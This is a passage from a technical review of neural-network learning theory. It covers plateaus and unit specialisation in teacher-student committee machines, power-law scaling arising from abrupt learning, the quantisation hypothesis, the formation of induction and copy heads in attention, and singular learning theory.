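The logarithm appears because Δ grows exponentially, so each tenfold increase takes the same time. With two units and η = 0.1, that time is about 350 examples per input. Δ therefore takes about 700 examples per input to grow from 0.001 to 0.1, and about 1,050 if it starts ten times closer to symmetry, at 0.0001. Doubling the learning rate halves these times. Saad and Solla confirmed in their three-unit example that the time on the plateau is inversely proportional to η when η is small.

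Random starting weights give overlaps of order 1/√d, so networks with more inputs start closer to symmetry. Ten times as many inputs reduce Δ₀ by a factor of about three and lengthen the plateau by about 175 examples per input at this learning rate. Saad and Solla drew the initial overlaps from the range 0 to 10⁻¹², values that would be typical of a network with about 10²⁴ inputs. Under the same formula, a two-unit student starting at 10⁻¹² would stay on the plateau for about 3,900 examples per input, compared with a few hundred for one with 1,000 inputs and random weights. The choice of starting point therefore accounts for much of the length of the plateaus in their graphs.

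Two units with exactly the same starting weights would never separate, because they would receive the same update at every step. Randomness in the examples would not change this, since both units receive the same examples. If the weights differ at all, however, random examples can also produce small differences in the overlaps of a finite network.

Saad and Solla found that the perfectly specialised state is unstable when the constant learning rate η is above roughly 5.4/K, so training cannot settle there. Vicente and Caticha (1997), in *Functional optimization of online algorithms in multilayer neural networks*, derived an update rule that maximises the average fall in error per example, and in their simulations the plateaus were far shorter than with ordinary gradient descent. *Analyzing Neural Scaling Laws in Two-Layer Networks with Power-Law Data Spectra* (2024) reports that correlations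 between input components also affect training.

### Students with units to spare

In the matched soft committee, specialisation is the only way to reach zero error, and the symmetric state is unstable. Any student that starts with a small difference in its overlaps will leave the plateau, given enough examples and a suitable learning rate, so specialisation is inevitable in this narrow sense. A student with more hidden units than its teacher can reach zero error in other ways, particularly if training also changes its output weights.

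Goldt and colleagues trained student networks with five S-shaped hidden units on a teacher network with two. When the output weights were fixed at 1, some student units aligned with the teacher's and the surplus ones picked up noise in the labels. When the output weights were also trained, two student units came to resemble the first teacher unit and three the second, and each group's output weights added up to roughly the teacher's. Each group averaged several noisy estimates of the same teacher unit, which reduced the error. Large students sometimes stayed for a long time on another plateau, with their units unevenly divided among the teacher's. The error there is only slightly higher than with an even division, so the force driving the student out is weak.

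This sharing also occurs when the output weights are not trained. In *Soft Mode in the Dynamics of Over-realizable On-line Learning*, Richert, Worschech and Rosenow (2021) fixed the output weights at smaller values for larger students. When a student with four units learned from a teacher with two, two student units specialised to each teacher unit. Smaller output weights also slow learning, and the plateau lengthened in proportion to the number of student units until Richert and colleagues raised the learning rate to compensate. After specialisation, the error fell only as 1/s², whereas it falls exponentially for a matched student. The decay was slower because shifting part of a pair's combined contribution from one unit to the other changes the output very little.

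Goldt and colleagues found no one-to-one alignment in ReLU students with surplus units. Every student unit kept some overlap with teacher units, and they attributed the difference to the activation function. Straat and Biehl (2019), in *On-line learning dynamics of ReLU neural networks using statistical physics techniques*, derived the corresponding equations for ReLU. In their first experiments, ReLU networks behaved much like networks with an S-shaped activation function, so it was unclear how much of Goldt and colleagues' result was due to the activation function and how much to other features of the set-up.

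### Starting weights that prevent specialisation

Jarvis, Lee and colleagues argue in *A Theory of Initialisation's Impact on Specialisation* (ICLR 2025) that the starting weights affect specialisation more than the activation function does. By choosing the starting weights carefully, they made a ReLU student specialise and a student with an S-shaped activation function fail to, the reverse of the pattern Goldt and colleagues had reported. They call a network specialised when one unit accounts for a feature while the others stay inactive. Two identical copies of a teacher unit, each with half the output weight, would not count as specialised, although they would reproduce the teacher just as well as one copy with the full weight.

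To find out which property of the starting weights is responsible, Jarvis and colleagues first analysed a network with two linear hidden units and one output. Each hidden unit forms a pathway with incoming weights w and an outgoing weight h. Under gradient descent with a small learning rate, h² and the squared length of w grow by the same amount, so their difference, the weight imbalance λ = h² − |w|², stays constant throughout training. The speed at which a pathway learns depends on

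k = √(4c² + λ²)

where c measures the correlation between input and target, for inputs with uncorrelated components of equal variance. If c is 1, increasing λ from 0 to 3 raises k from 2 to about 3.6.

Both pathways fit the same data, so as the faster one reduces the error, it leaves less correlation for the slower one to learn from, which slows it further. If the faster pathway finishes before the other has begun to grow, the network ends up with one active unit and one idle one. Jarvis and colleagues calculated the outcome for many pairs of imbalances, considering only outgoing weights larger than incoming ones, and found a sharp boundary between specialised and unspecialised networks. The outcome depends on the relative imbalance, with a larger λ in the fast pathway favouring specialisation and a larger λ in the slow pathway counteracting it.

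Linear units never specialise at equilibrium. In the model of Jarvis and colleagues, units specialise only because their starting weights are imbalanced and gradient descent preserves that imbalance. A long, noisy training process would lose the information about the starting weights. A specialised unit can therefore reflect how training began rather than the structure of the task.

Jarvis and colleagues' second model uses the equations of Saad and Solla, extended to trainable output weights. The teacher has one hidden unit and the student has two, with initial output weights r cos θ and r sin θ. At θ = 0 only one unit has a nonzero output weight, and at θ = π/4 the two weights are equal. To measure specialisation after training, they calculated the entropy of the units' shares of the total activity and output weight. This entropy measures how even the shares are and is separate from the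 entropy H in the free energy. It is highest, at ln 2 (about 0.69), when the two shares are equal, and zero when only one unit is active.

Asymmetry in the initial output weights influenced specialisation most, for both ReLU and S-shaped units, and the overall size of the weights in each layer also mattered. The paper's abstract attributes specialisation to high weight entropy, but by the definition in its main text, equal output weights have the highest entropy and are the least likely to lead to specialisation. The results are consistent with unequal, low-entropy output weights favouring specialisation.

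Jarvis and colleagues found what they call preliminary evidence for the role of imbalance in a larger network. They trained a β-VAE, a network that compresses images into a few numbers and reconstructs the images from them, on pictures of simple three-dimensional shapes. They multiplied the usual starting weights of the encoder's earlier layers by a gain g and those of its last layer by 1/g. When g was smaller, the numbers corresponded more cleanly to separate properties of the scene, and the reconstruction error was almost the same.

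### Consequences for learning a second task

Two students with the same error on a task can differ in how well they learn the next one. Jarvis and colleagues trained a student on one teacher and then on a second whose similarity to the first they could adjust. The student used the same hidden units for both tasks but separate output weights. Forgetting is the increase in error on the first task during training on the second.

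A specialised student can have an idle unit left for the new task. If the tasks are very different, it can use that unit and leave the unit that learned the first task mostly unchanged. If they are nearly identical, little needs to change. Forgetting is worst at intermediate similarity, when the student reuses the occupied unit and alters it. A student that did not specialise has no idle unit, so it reuses all its units, and forgetting decreases steadily as the tasks become more similar. Large, unequal output weights for the second task can produce the same steady decrease in a specialised student by leading it to reuse the occupied unit. Experiments with a task built from images of handwritten digits gave qualitatively similar results.

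Elastic weight consolidation is designed to reduce forgetting by estimating how important each weight was for the first task and penalising changes to the important ones during the second. In a specialised student, this protected the active unit and left the idle one free to learn, and penalty strengths of 0.01 and 0.0001 both gave low errors on the two tasks. In an unspecialised student, both units were equally important, so the method had no basis for protecting one over the other. A strength of 1 prevented the student from learning the second task, and a strength of 0.000001 let it forget the first.

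These experiments show that a network need not specialise when it has several equally good ways to represent a task. They do not contradict Saad and Solla's result for matched networks, where the unspecialised state has a higher error. Large trained networks often have spare units, so in this respect they are probably more like Jarvis and colleagues' student networks. But the inputs in these models were mostly random Gaussian numbers, and the tasks were very simple.

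### Comparison with an equilibrium transition

Equilibrium transitions and plateaus in online learning both arise from permutation symmetry, so Biehl and colleagues call them counterparts. The same Δ measures the loss of that symmetry in both. *Unified Description of Learning Dynamics in the Soft Committee Machine* (2025) uses the term "symmetric plateau" for the flat part of an equilibrium learning curve, although the curve's horizontal axis is the amount of data, not training time.

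The symmetric state breaks down for different reasons in the two theories. At equilibrium, entropy keeps it stable until the student has enough data. Online learning with a small learning rate follows the slope of the expected error, as if the data were unlimited, and entropy has no effect. The symmetric state is unstable from the start, the growth rate η/τ does not change when the student leaves the plateau, and no control parameter passes through a critical value. A steep fall in error is therefore poor evidence of a threshold. The same caution applies to grokking, a late jump in test accuracy after a network has already fitted its training data.

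The number of examples also plays different roles in the two theories. In the equilibrium theory, s is the size of a fixed training set that the student can train on indefinitely. In online learning, s is both the amount of data and the training time, so a student may remain unspecialised because it has taken too few steps. Suppose two students, each with two hidden units, start with Δ = 0.001 and each spend 500 examples per input on the plateau. With η = 0.1, Δ reaches only about 0.03. With η = 0.2, it grows several hundredfold, and the units are well on their way to specialising.

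The distinction between continuous and first-order transitions does not carry over directly to online gradient descent either. At equilibrium, a barrier can hold three or more S-shaped units in the symmetric state. Online gradient descent has no such barrier, and Saad and Solla's three-unit student leaves the plateau along an unstable direction. For large K, though, both theories predict that the symmetric state lasts for a long time. Biehl and colleagues calculated that at equilibrium it remains locally stable until βs reaches 4πK². In online learning, τ approaches 2πK and η has to stay below about 5.4/K, so the number of examples per input spent on the plateau grows at least as K², multiplied by the logarithm of the initial asymmetry. The formula for τ assumes a small learning rate, so the K² growth is more trustworthy than its constant.

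All the units in these examples separate at about the same time because the teacher's units are equally important. Saad and Solla found that when some teacher units contribute more than others, the student leaves the symmetric state in several steps, learning the most important teacher units first. Goldt, Mézard and colleagues (2020), in *Modelling the influence of data structure on learning in neural networks*, also observed specialisation with correlated inputs confined to a lower-dimensional surface, as images approximately are.

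## Wide networks, where units specialise one after another

Barbier and colleagues study networks in which, unlike in the narrow committee machine, the number of hidden units K grows in proportion to the input dimension d. In most of their experiments K is half of d, so a network with 150 inputs has 75 hidden units and 11,250 incoming weights. Because the number of weights grows as d², the sample ratio s is the number of examples divided by d². At s = 1, this network receives 22,500 examples, or two per weight.

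The set-up is otherwise close to the earlier equilibrium theory based on the posterior, with some noise in the labels. The teacher's units also have output weights v, which can differ between units. With little data, the student is in what Barbier and colleagues call the universal phase, where none of its units aligns with a teacher unit. With more data, it enters the specialisation phase, where the units with the largest output weights align first.

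### Learning without specialised units

An activation function can be written as a sum of constant, linear, quadratic, cubic and higher-order parts. The teacher's output splits in the same way, and each part depends on the weights through its own table of numbers. For 150 inputs, the linear part depends on 150 numbers, the quadratic part on a symmetric matrix with 11,325 different entries, and the cubic part on a table with 573,800. A student with a few tens of thousands of examples can determine the linear part almost exactly and the quadratic part fairly well, but it has far too few to work out the cubic table entry by entry.

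However, the same 11,250 weights generate all of these tables, so a student whose units match the teacher's gets every part right at once. Until a student's units align with the teacher's, the cubic and higher parts act as extra noise in the labels, and the student can learn at best a quadratic approximation of the teacher.

The quadratic approximation doesn't determine the individual teacher units. If two teacher units have equal output weights and weight vectors w₁ and w₂, replacing these vectors with (w₁ + w₂)/√2 and (w₁ − w₂)/√2 leaves the quadratic matrix unchanged, so a student can fit the matrix perfectly with units that are mixtures of the teacher's. The phase is "universal" because the error does not depend on the distribution of the teacher's hidden weights. Barbier and colleagues' results matched the theory for both Gaussian weights and weights of +1 or −1.

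The shape of the error curve in this phase depends on the activation function. The S-shaped function tanh has no quadratic part, so once the student has learned the linear part, the error stays flat until the specialisation transition and then drops suddenly. With ReLU, which does have a quadratic part, the error also falls before the transition. A wide network can therefore improve steadily with more data even though none of its units has specialised.

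### Why units with large output weights align first

For S-shaped units with Gaussian hidden weights and label noise of variance σ², the formula of Barbier and colleagues reduces to minimising

s ln(σ² + ε) + (K/d)⟨−ln(1 − R) − R⟩, with ε = ⟨v²[g(1) − g(R)]⟩

where R is a student unit's overlap with its own teacher unit, angle brackets denote an average over units, and ε is the error apart from label noise. The function g depends on the activation function and grows as R³ when R is small. As in the free energy of the narrow networks, the first term favours a low error and the second is the entropy that the student gives up when its units align.

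The entropy cost of aligning a unit does not depend on its output weight, but the reduction in error is proportional to v². For a small group of units that share the output weight v, alignment lowers the total once

s > C (K/d)(σ² + ε)/v²

where C is a constant that depends on the activation function. A unit with three times the output weight needs only a ninth of the data. The error ε appears next to the label noise because whatever the student has not yet learned obscures the rest, so each group that aligns makes the next one easier to learn. The overlap jumps when a group aligns, because a slight alignment never pays, just as in large committees of S-shaped units.

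If all output weights are equal, every unit meets the condition at the same s, and all the units specialise together in a single transition. With tanh(2x) as the activation function, K = d/2 and σ² = 0.1, the formula gives a transition at s ≈ 1.7. Barbier and colleagues also studied a teacher whose output weights take the values ±1.34 and ±0.45 equally often. For this teacher, the formula gives a first transition near s = 1, for the units with the larger weights, and a second near 5.5, for those with the smaller weights. They place the second at about 5 and note that it has only a small effect on the error. This is expected because the units with the smaller weights supply a tenth of the total squared output weight.

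Gaussian output weights take a continuous range of values, so in the limit of infinite size there are infinitely many transitions. For ReLU units and almost noiseless labels, Barbier and colleagues calculate that specialisation starts at the first of these, at s = 0.02, compared with s = 0.22 when all output weights are equal.

### Tests of the predicted error

Barbier and colleagues tested the theory with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, which samples from the posterior by simulating a particle that moves through the space of weights and favours regions of high probability. With d = 150, K = 75 and Gaussian output weights, they measured the error on 100,000 new inputs and averaged it over ten random teachers and training sets. The measured errors followed the predicted curves for both ReLU and tanh(2x). Because they started the sampler close to the teacher's weights, this agreement confirms the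 predicted error of the specialised state but does not show that a student could reach that state without such a start.

The same experiment included a random-feature model, which fixes its hidden weights at random values and trains only its output weights. It had 33,750 hidden units and about three times as many trainable weights as the student, and its regularisation strength was tuned by cross-validation. Its error was still higher than the student's. Barbier and colleagues attribute the gap to specialisation, which is impossible when the hidden weights are fixed.

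Another test used MNIST images of handwritten digits, reduced to 12 by 12 pixels, instead of Gaussian inputs. With the 60,000 training images, s can reach about 2.9. A theory that uses only the correlations between pixels predicted the error well except at small s, where a few very strong correlations probably caused the discrepancy. The labels came from a random teacher network and were unrelated to the digit shown. The test therefore supports the theory for realistic inputs but not for a realistic task, and it covers only activation functions without a quadratic part.

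The theory is not fully proved. Barbier and colleagues conjecture that it is exact for a single hidden layer when the activation function has no quadratic part. When the function has a quadratic part, as ReLU does, the calculation may involve an approximation. In one such case, an overlap measured in long simulations settled about 1% away from its predicted value.

### Students that stay in the universal phase

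Starting from random weights, Hamiltonian Monte Carlo quickly reached the universal error and then stalled, even where the specialised state was far more probable. ADAM, a widely used form of gradient descent that adapts the step size for each weight, also stalled. In a systematic test of ADAM with ReLU units, s was 5, more than twenty times the threshold for equal output weights. The best possible error was about 0.00001 and the universal error about 0.012. Barbier and colleagues counted the updates ADAM needed to get clearly below the universal error. For output weights that were all 1, or randomly +1 or −1, an exponential function of d fitted the counts better than a power law.

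With Gaussian output weights the result was inconclusive, because which curve fitted better depended on the target error level. Unequal output weights may therefore help an algorithm as well as lower the threshold. The experiments were limited in size, so even the exponential fits are evidence of hardness rather than proof. If those fits are right, a large network with equal output weights can have ample data to specialise and still not do so in any practical training time.

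The ReLU students stalled at about twice the universal error because ADAM produces a single network, and a single network drawn at random from the posterior has twice the squared error of an average over many such networks. An average over m of them has 1 + 1/m times the universal error. When Barbier and colleagues gave the student 500 hidden units to learn from a teacher with 100, ADAM's error matched the prediction for an average over five networks, 1.2 times the universal error. The extra units acted like several unspecialised students whose predictions are averaged, so they brought the error close to the universal level without helping the student to specialise.

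### Networks with two or more hidden layers

With two hidden layers of tanh units and Gaussian output weights, the layer nearer the input specialises first. Each second-layer weight connects to a particular first-layer unit, so matching the teacher's second-layer weights doesn't help while the first-layer units are still mixtures. The second layer's overlap appears in the formula only multiplied by a function of the first layer's overlap, and this product is zero until the first layer specialises.

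The first layer can specialise alone because the second layer's response is partly linear and so passes some of the first layer's signals straight to the output. Each first-layer unit therefore has an effective output weight. This weight is the sum of many random contributions, so it is approximately Gaussian even if the teacher's actual output weights are all equal. Some first-layer units affect the output much more than others, and the student learns those first.

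Simulations with equal output weights showed an intermediate state of this kind. At s = 4, Hamiltonian Monte Carlo from a random start got stuck with the first layer specialised but not the second. ADAM stalled earlier, with neither layer specialised, and Barbier and colleagues do not know why the two methods differ.

The solution for three or more hidden layers covers only activation functions without linear or quadratic parts. With these functions, all layers specialise at the same s, although the overlaps after the transition are smaller in layers further from the input. Whether layers specialise strictly one after another therefore depends on the activation function. Teachers with more layers also required more data per layer.

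In all of these calculations, the units specialise one after another as the amount of data increases, and Barbier and colleagues make no theoretical claim about the course of training. A student with a fixed, large dataset might pass through the same sequence over time, but showing this would require a theory of gradient descent.

### How abrupt events add up to a power law

In language models and other large networks, the loss often falls as a smooth power law of training time, data or model size. Suppose a teacher has many units, numbered p = 1, 2, 3 and so on, and the strength (output weight) of unit p is p^(−β). Until the student learns unit p, that unit adds p^(−2β) to the squared error. Suppose also that the student learns each unit in a single jump, at a time proportional to p^β, so a unit half as strong takes twice as long to learn.

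If we choose the unit of time so that the constant is 1, the student has learned the first t^(1/β) units by time t. The remaining error is the sum of q^(−2β) over all later units q, which is approximately

t^(−(2β−1)/β)/(2β − 1)

The exponent β has to be greater than 1/2, because otherwise the total error of infinitely many units would be infinite.

With β = 1, the student learns unit p at time p and removes 1/p² from the error, so the remaining error is about 1/t. It falls from 1.645 at the start to 0.095 at t = 10 and 0.00995 at t = 100. Learning the first unit removes 61% of the remaining error, the tenth 9.5% and the hundredth 1%. On logarithmic axes, the error curve would show clear steps at first and then look like a smooth straight line, although the student learns every unit as abruptly as the first.

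Ren, Nichani and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence and scaling laws in SGD learning of shallow neural networks*, prove that gradient descent can behave in this way. Their teacher's units respond to directions at right angles to one another, and the student sees each random Gaussian example once. The activation function is symmetric about zero and has no quadratic part, so the training signal is very weak while the overlaps are small. In their simplest example, a fourth-degree polynomial, let u be the square of a student unit's overlap with a teacher unit of strength a. While u is small, it grows as du/dt = 8au², where t is the learning rate times the number of steps, so

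u(t) = 1/(1/u₀ − 8at)

where u₀ is the starting value. The denominator reaches zero at t = 1/(8au₀), which is approximately when the student learns the unit. This time is inversely proportional to the unit's strength, as in the illustration. With 1,000 inputs, a typical u₀ is 0.001, and a unit of strength 1 has a learning time of 125. After half of that time u is only 0.002, after 90% it is 0.01, and after 99% it is 0.1. In the soft committee machine of Saad and Solla, the difference between units grows exponentially at a constant rate. Here the growth rate itself rises with u, so the change is even more abrupt.

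A network with many units is harder to analyse because several student units could move towards the same teacher unit. Ren and colleagues show that with very small starting weights, the student units barely affect one another at first. Once one of them has learned a teacher unit, that teacher unit no longer contributes to the error and stops attracting the others. The order in which teacher units are learned depends on both the strength of each one and the best starting overlap that any student unit has with it, so a weaker unit can be learned before a slightly stronger one. Surplus student units keep weights close to zero, whereas in some experiments by Goldt and colleagues several student units shared one teacher unit.

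The proof assumes that the number of teacher units is at most a small power of d and that each student unit's output weight is tied to the length of its weight vector. Under these assumptions, the loss decays with exponent (2β − 1)/β until it reaches a floor set by the student's width. A student with m units can learn roughly the m strongest teacher units, which leaves an error proportional to m^(1−2β), up to logarithmic factors.

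Ren and colleagues also trained students of different widths on a teacher with 2,048 inputs, 1,024 units and β = 0.8, which is more units than their proof covers. They computed the expected error exactly instead of estimating it from random examples, so the simulation does not test the effect of sampling noise. The theory predicts that the best student's loss for a given amount of compute falls as compute to the power −1/3. The measured slope was slightly steeper, which they attribute to the finite number of teacher units.

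The exponent also depends on the choice of learning rate. A weaker unit needs a smaller learning rate, or random fluctuations will hide its signal. If the learning rate suits the weakest unit that the student can learn with n examples, learning unit p takes a number of examples proportional to p^(2β), and the loss falls as n^(−(2β−1)/(2β)). With β = 1, the loss falls as 1/√n instead of 1/t. The threshold of Barbier and colleagues would give the same exponent if label noise dominated the error, because the data a unit needs is then proportional to 1/v². The same strengths can thus produce different power laws, so a measured exponent alone is not enough to infer the strengths.

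### The quantisation hypothesis

The idea that many abrupt events lie behind smooth scaling is older than this proof. *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* (Michaud, Liu and colleagues, 2023) proposed that a network's knowledge and skills come in discrete chunks, called quanta, and that training adds them one by one, starting with the most often used. Suppose the nth quantum is needed with frequency proportional to n^(−z), where z is greater than 1. A network that has learned the first n quanta still fails on the rest, so its loss is proportional to n^(−(z−1)). If the number of quanta a network can hold is proportional to its size, the exponent for model size is also z − 1. If the time to learn a quantum is inversely proportional to its frequency, the exponent for training time is (z − 1)/z. For z = 2, the loss falls as 1/size and as 1/√time.

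Michaud and colleagues confirmed the predicted scaling on toy datasets. For language models, they used gradients to group predictions that seemed to rely on the same skill. They tentatively found that the skills' frequencies roughly follow a power law that fits the measured scaling exponent. This evidence is much weaker than in the teacher-student setting, where the units to be learned are known in advance. Even if the groups are real, a quantum is a skill of the network, and several units may share it.

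According to *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025), the model based on this hypothesis predicts the exponent for model size accurately but usually underestimates the one for training time. The paper also offers an alternative, the Domino model, in which a network learns its skills one after another and each takes equally long. This makes the two exponents equal, which appears closer to published results. The paper does not claim that the Domino model fully describes scaling, and for z = 1 both models wrongly predict that larger networks perform no better.

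*Neural Scaling Laws Rooted in the Data Distribution* (2024) derives a power-law distribution of subtasks instead of assuming one, which supports the hypothesis. But its model suggests that networks learn the subtasks gradually and in parallel rather than one at a time. Power laws can also arise without a power law in the importance of subtasks. In *The semantic landscape paradigm for neural networks* (2023), a network has to cross barriers to reach better solutions, and an exponential distribution of barriers is enough to produce power-law waiting times.

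### Smooth loss from gradual learning

Gradual learning can produce the same power law as abrupt learning. In the example with β = 1, the student could instead learn all the units at once, each at its own speed, so that unit p's share of the error shrinks smoothly as e^(−t/p)/p². For large t, these shares still add up to about 1/t, with the same constant as before. Ren and colleagues point out that their exponent for a well-chosen learning rate also agrees with earlier results for linear models, which have no hidden units that could specialise.

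A smooth loss curve therefore does not show whether single units specialised abruptly or gradually. Distinguishing the two requires measuring individual units during training, such as their overlaps with a teacher or, in a network without one, the effect of ablating them. In the example, the two students have almost the same total error at t = 50, but the student that learns in jumps has made no progress on unit 100, while the gradual learner has already removed 39% of that unit's share of the error.

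## Abrupt formation of attention heads

Attention heads are easy to follow during training because a head's attention pattern shows which parts of a text it uses. Language models process text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each position, a head computes a score for every position it can use, and the softmax function turns these scores into shares of attention that add up to 1. For example, scores of 2, 0 and 0 become shares of about 0.79, 0.11 and 0.11. The head then passes on an average of the information at those positions, weighted by their shares.

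### Copy heads and induction heads

An induction head continues a sequence that occurred earlier in the same text. Suppose a story introduces a character called Ada Quill. When "Ada" comes up again, the induction head attends to the token that followed it last time and makes the model more likely to predict "Quill". This requires two heads in different layers. In the earlier layer, a previous-token head, also called a copy head, copies the identity of each token to the position after it, so the position of "Quill" carries the information that "Ada" came before it. In the later layer, the induction head compares the current token with this information and attends to the position where they match. This can work even if the name never appeared in the training data, so it is a simple form of in-context learning, in which a network uses information in the prompt without any change to its weights.

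Olsson, Elhage and colleagues reported in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) that induction heads form abruptly as language models train, and that in-context learning improves sharply at about the same time. They also argued that in large models these heads contribute substantially to in-context learning in general, not only to the literal repetition of sequences.

Later ablation experiments support the causal role of induction heads. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that removing all induction heads from models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters reduced their predictions on synthetic token sequences to chance. A model with 3 billion parameters did much worse without its induction heads but stayed above chance. Removing the same number of other heads had little effect. These experiments used fully trained models,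 so they do not show how suddenly the heads form.

Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025), in *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, studied how induction heads form in a modified two-layer transformer. They proved that training stays within 19 dimensions of the weight space, and in their experiments only three of these accounted for the induction head. The time until the head emerged grew with the square of the context length. Lavie, Fischer and colleagues (2026), in *Phase Transitions in Attention*, caution that such a well-defined timescale cannot distinguish a phase transition from a gradual crossover, because both can have one.

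### Attention by position or by meaning

A solvable model can be used to determine whether a transition exists, at least for its own simplified head. Cui, Behrens and colleagues (2024), in *A Phase Transition between Positional and Semantic Learning in a Solvable Model*, analysed a single attention head that reads sentences of two tokens, where each token is a vector of d random Gaussian numbers. The model adds a fixed positional encoding vector to each token to mark its place. It then takes the dot product of each result with the same trainable weight vector, which gives two numbers, h₁ and h₂. The attention score between positions i and j is the product of h_i and h_j.

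The teacher mixes two attention patterns. The first depends on what the tokens are, through the teacher's own weight vector. The second is a fixed table in which each position gives 60% of its attention to itself and 40% to the other position. A number ω between 0 and 1 sets how much the fixed table contributes.

Two order parameters describe the student's weight vector: R, its overlap with the teacher's weight vector, and m, its overlap with the positional encoding. The control parameter is the sample ratio s, the number of sentences divided by d. Cui and colleagues found that the training loss, which includes a penalty on large weights, has two competing minima. At the positional minimum, m is positive and R is zero. The encodings of the two positions are opposite vectors, so h₁ and h₂ tend to have opposite signs. Each position then tends to have a positive score with itself and a negative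 score with the other, which imitates the fixed table. At the semantic minimum, R is positive and m is zero, so attention depends on the tokens' content.

The positional minimum is lower when data are scarce, but the semantic minimum becomes lower once s passes a critical value. Both order parameters jump at this value, so the transition is first-order in the sense used for committee machines. The critical value rises with ω because a larger ω makes the content-dependent part of the teacher's output weaker and harder to detect.

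Cui and colleagues also trained a simpler model that could learn only a fixed attention table. This model made smaller errors than the attention head as long as the head used position. The head did better only when it had enough data to reach the semantic minimum, and in some settings it needed even more.

Gradient descent with 1,000 input dimensions agreed well with the theory when it started at the positional encoding or at the teacher's weights. From random starting weights, however, it could reach either minimum or get stuck in another one. The theory therefore identifies which solution fits the training set best but does not predict which one ordinary training will find. With only one head, there is also no permutation symmetry to break, so the change in the head's method does not produce a division of labour.

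### Several heads on one task

Attention heads do divide the labour in the model that Catteau and colleagues used to calculate their thresholds. Each sequence is random noise, but one token also contains a signal, and the network has to pick out that token. In one version, part of the signal is the same in every sequence and another part flips its sign at random. A head that gives high scores to one sign gives low scores to the other, so two identical heads can use only the constant part. Above a critical sample ratio, one head adapts to the positive sign and the other to the negative. The transition is continuous, and the simulated networks reached the predicted minimum from random starting weights.

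In *Specialization of softmax attention heads* (2026), Sagitova, Duranthon and Zdeborová had earlier studied how heads separate during training in the same model. When they increased the number of heads from two to eight, some heads moved further from the direction common to all sequences than any did in the smaller networks.

Catteau and colleagues connected the two approaches for a version of the model in which every part of the signal varies at random. They considered very strong regularisation for the equilibrium theory and very small starting weights, of size η₀, for online training. In these limits,

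critical sample ratio / regularisation strength = time to specialise / ln(√d/η₀) = 1/C

where C measures how steeply the expected loss curves downwards from the state in which all heads are alike. A larger C means that heads specialise both with less data and sooner in training. The equilibrium threshold and the escape from a plateau therefore have a common cause here, even though entropy plays no part in online training. The formula covers only the first specialisation, and only where the symmetric state becomes unstable. It does not apply directly to a first-order transition, which can occur while the old state is still stable.

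### A first-order transition for copy heads

Lavie and colleagues developed a theory of the copy head, the earlier of the two heads that induction requires. Their network has one layer and one head. Each training sequence contains L tokens drawn at random from a vocabulary of size V, and at every position the network has to output the previous token, or the sequence's last token if the position is the first. The network is trained directly on this task, whereas language models develop copy heads while learning to predict the next token.

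The theory calculates the posterior probability of each attention pattern, given P training sequences. To make this possible, it assumes infinitely many embedding dimensions, long sequences and strong label noise, and it replaces the training set with an average over all possible sequences. It also assumes the pattern is a mixture of uniform attention and perfect copying. The symmetry of the task suggests this mixture, which accounted for almost all of the attention pattern in the trained softmax networks.

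With softmax attention, one number describes the mixture: the gap g by which the score of the previous token exceeds the other scores. The previous token then gets a share of attention equal to

e^g / (e^g + L − 1)

With 25 positions, the previous token's share of attention is 4% at g = 0, 10% at g = 1, 24% at g = 2, 46% at g = 3 and 69% at g = 4. The prior penalises the gap g in proportion to g². While the share is small, it grows almost exponentially with g, and the improvement in fit is roughly proportional to its square. Over a middle range of g, the improvement in fit can therefore grow faster than the penalty. For some values of P this produces two minima, one with nearly uniform attention and one with a clear preference for the previous token, and the states between them are less probable than either.

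For L = 25 and V = 5, the two minima are equally deep at P ≈ 300, where the most probable pattern jumps from one to the other in a first-order transition. For long sequences, the critical P grows as L ln² L. The logarithm is squared because the previous token gets half of the attention only when the gap g reaches ln(L − 1), and the penalty for that gap is g².

Linear attention uses the scores themselves, divided by L, so its values can be negative and need not add up to 1. The head can therefore switch off completely, which softmax does not allow. Reversing the signs of all the attention values and of the output weights leaves the network's function unchanged. According to the theory, this symmetry breaks in a continuous transition at P ≈ 23, when uniform attention grows from zero and the network starts to use the overall token frequencies in the sequence. Copying gradually replaces uniform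 attention from P ≈ 320 onwards.

The calculated order parameters change smoothly, which is evidence that this later change is a crossover. Lavie and colleagues argue that it cannot be another phase transition because the symmetry is already broken. Their argument is weaker evidence because it excludes only another symmetry-breaking transition, and a first-order transition can occur without a symmetry to break, as in the softmax case.

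The researchers compared the theory with networks of the same design, training ten at each of 14 dataset sizes between 1 and 800 sequences. The order parameters followed the predictions closely, and the thresholds moved as calculated when L and V changed. With the optimiser Adam, every softmax network reached the predicted state. Some linear networks got stuck in worse minima, and the researchers excluded those runs because of their higher loss.

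They also sampled from the posterior with Langevin dynamics, which is gradient descent with added noise. Each sampling run started from the solution found by Adam, so the samples' agreement with the theory is not fully independent evidence. The paper is also inconsistent about where the continuous transition in linear attention occurs, giving P ≈ 23 in the theory but P ≈ 100 in the description of the experiments.

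Lavie and colleagues conclude that an ability appears without warning at a first-order transition, whereas growing fluctuations precede a continuous one. They compare separate networks trained on different amounts of data. Within a single training run, the weights change in small steps, so the attention pattern must pass through intermediate states, even if quickly. The theory predicts how much data a copy head needs in this task, but it does not yet explain why induction heads form abruptly during language model training.

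### Loss and degeneracy

Sumio Watanabe's singular learning theory describes a similar competition without requiring a teacher network or a known list of attention patterns. It replaces overlaps with a measure of how degenerate a minimum is. A minimum is degenerate if the weights can change in some directions with little or no effect on the loss. For instance, if a hidden unit has an output weight of zero, its incoming weights can take any value without changing what the network computes.

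The learning coefficient λ measures this degeneracy. The volume of weight settings whose loss is within ε of the minimum shrinks roughly as ε to the power λ as ε approaches zero, so each halving of the excess loss requires about λ more bits to specify the weights. If the loss is w² for a single weight w, the volume is proportional to √ε and λ is 1/2. For the flatter loss w⁴, λ is 1/4. A minimum at which the loss curves upwards in all k directions has λ = k/2, and degeneracy lowers this value.

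For a large number n of training examples, the free energy of the region around a minimum is approximately

F = nL + λ ln n

where L is the loss per example at the minimum. (Unlike the free energy of the committee machines, this one is not divided by the input dimension.) Suppose that one solution has a loss of 0.50 and a λ of 10, and another has a loss of 0.49 and a λ of 100. The simpler solution has the lower free energy until n reaches about 104,000. Beyond that number, the advantage in loss outweighs the extra complexity, and the posterior moves to the other solution.

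The local learning coefficient applies the same definition near one particular setting of the weights, w\*. Researchers estimate it by sampling nearby settings and measuring how much the loss rises on average:

λ̂ = nβ [average loss of the samples − loss at w\*]

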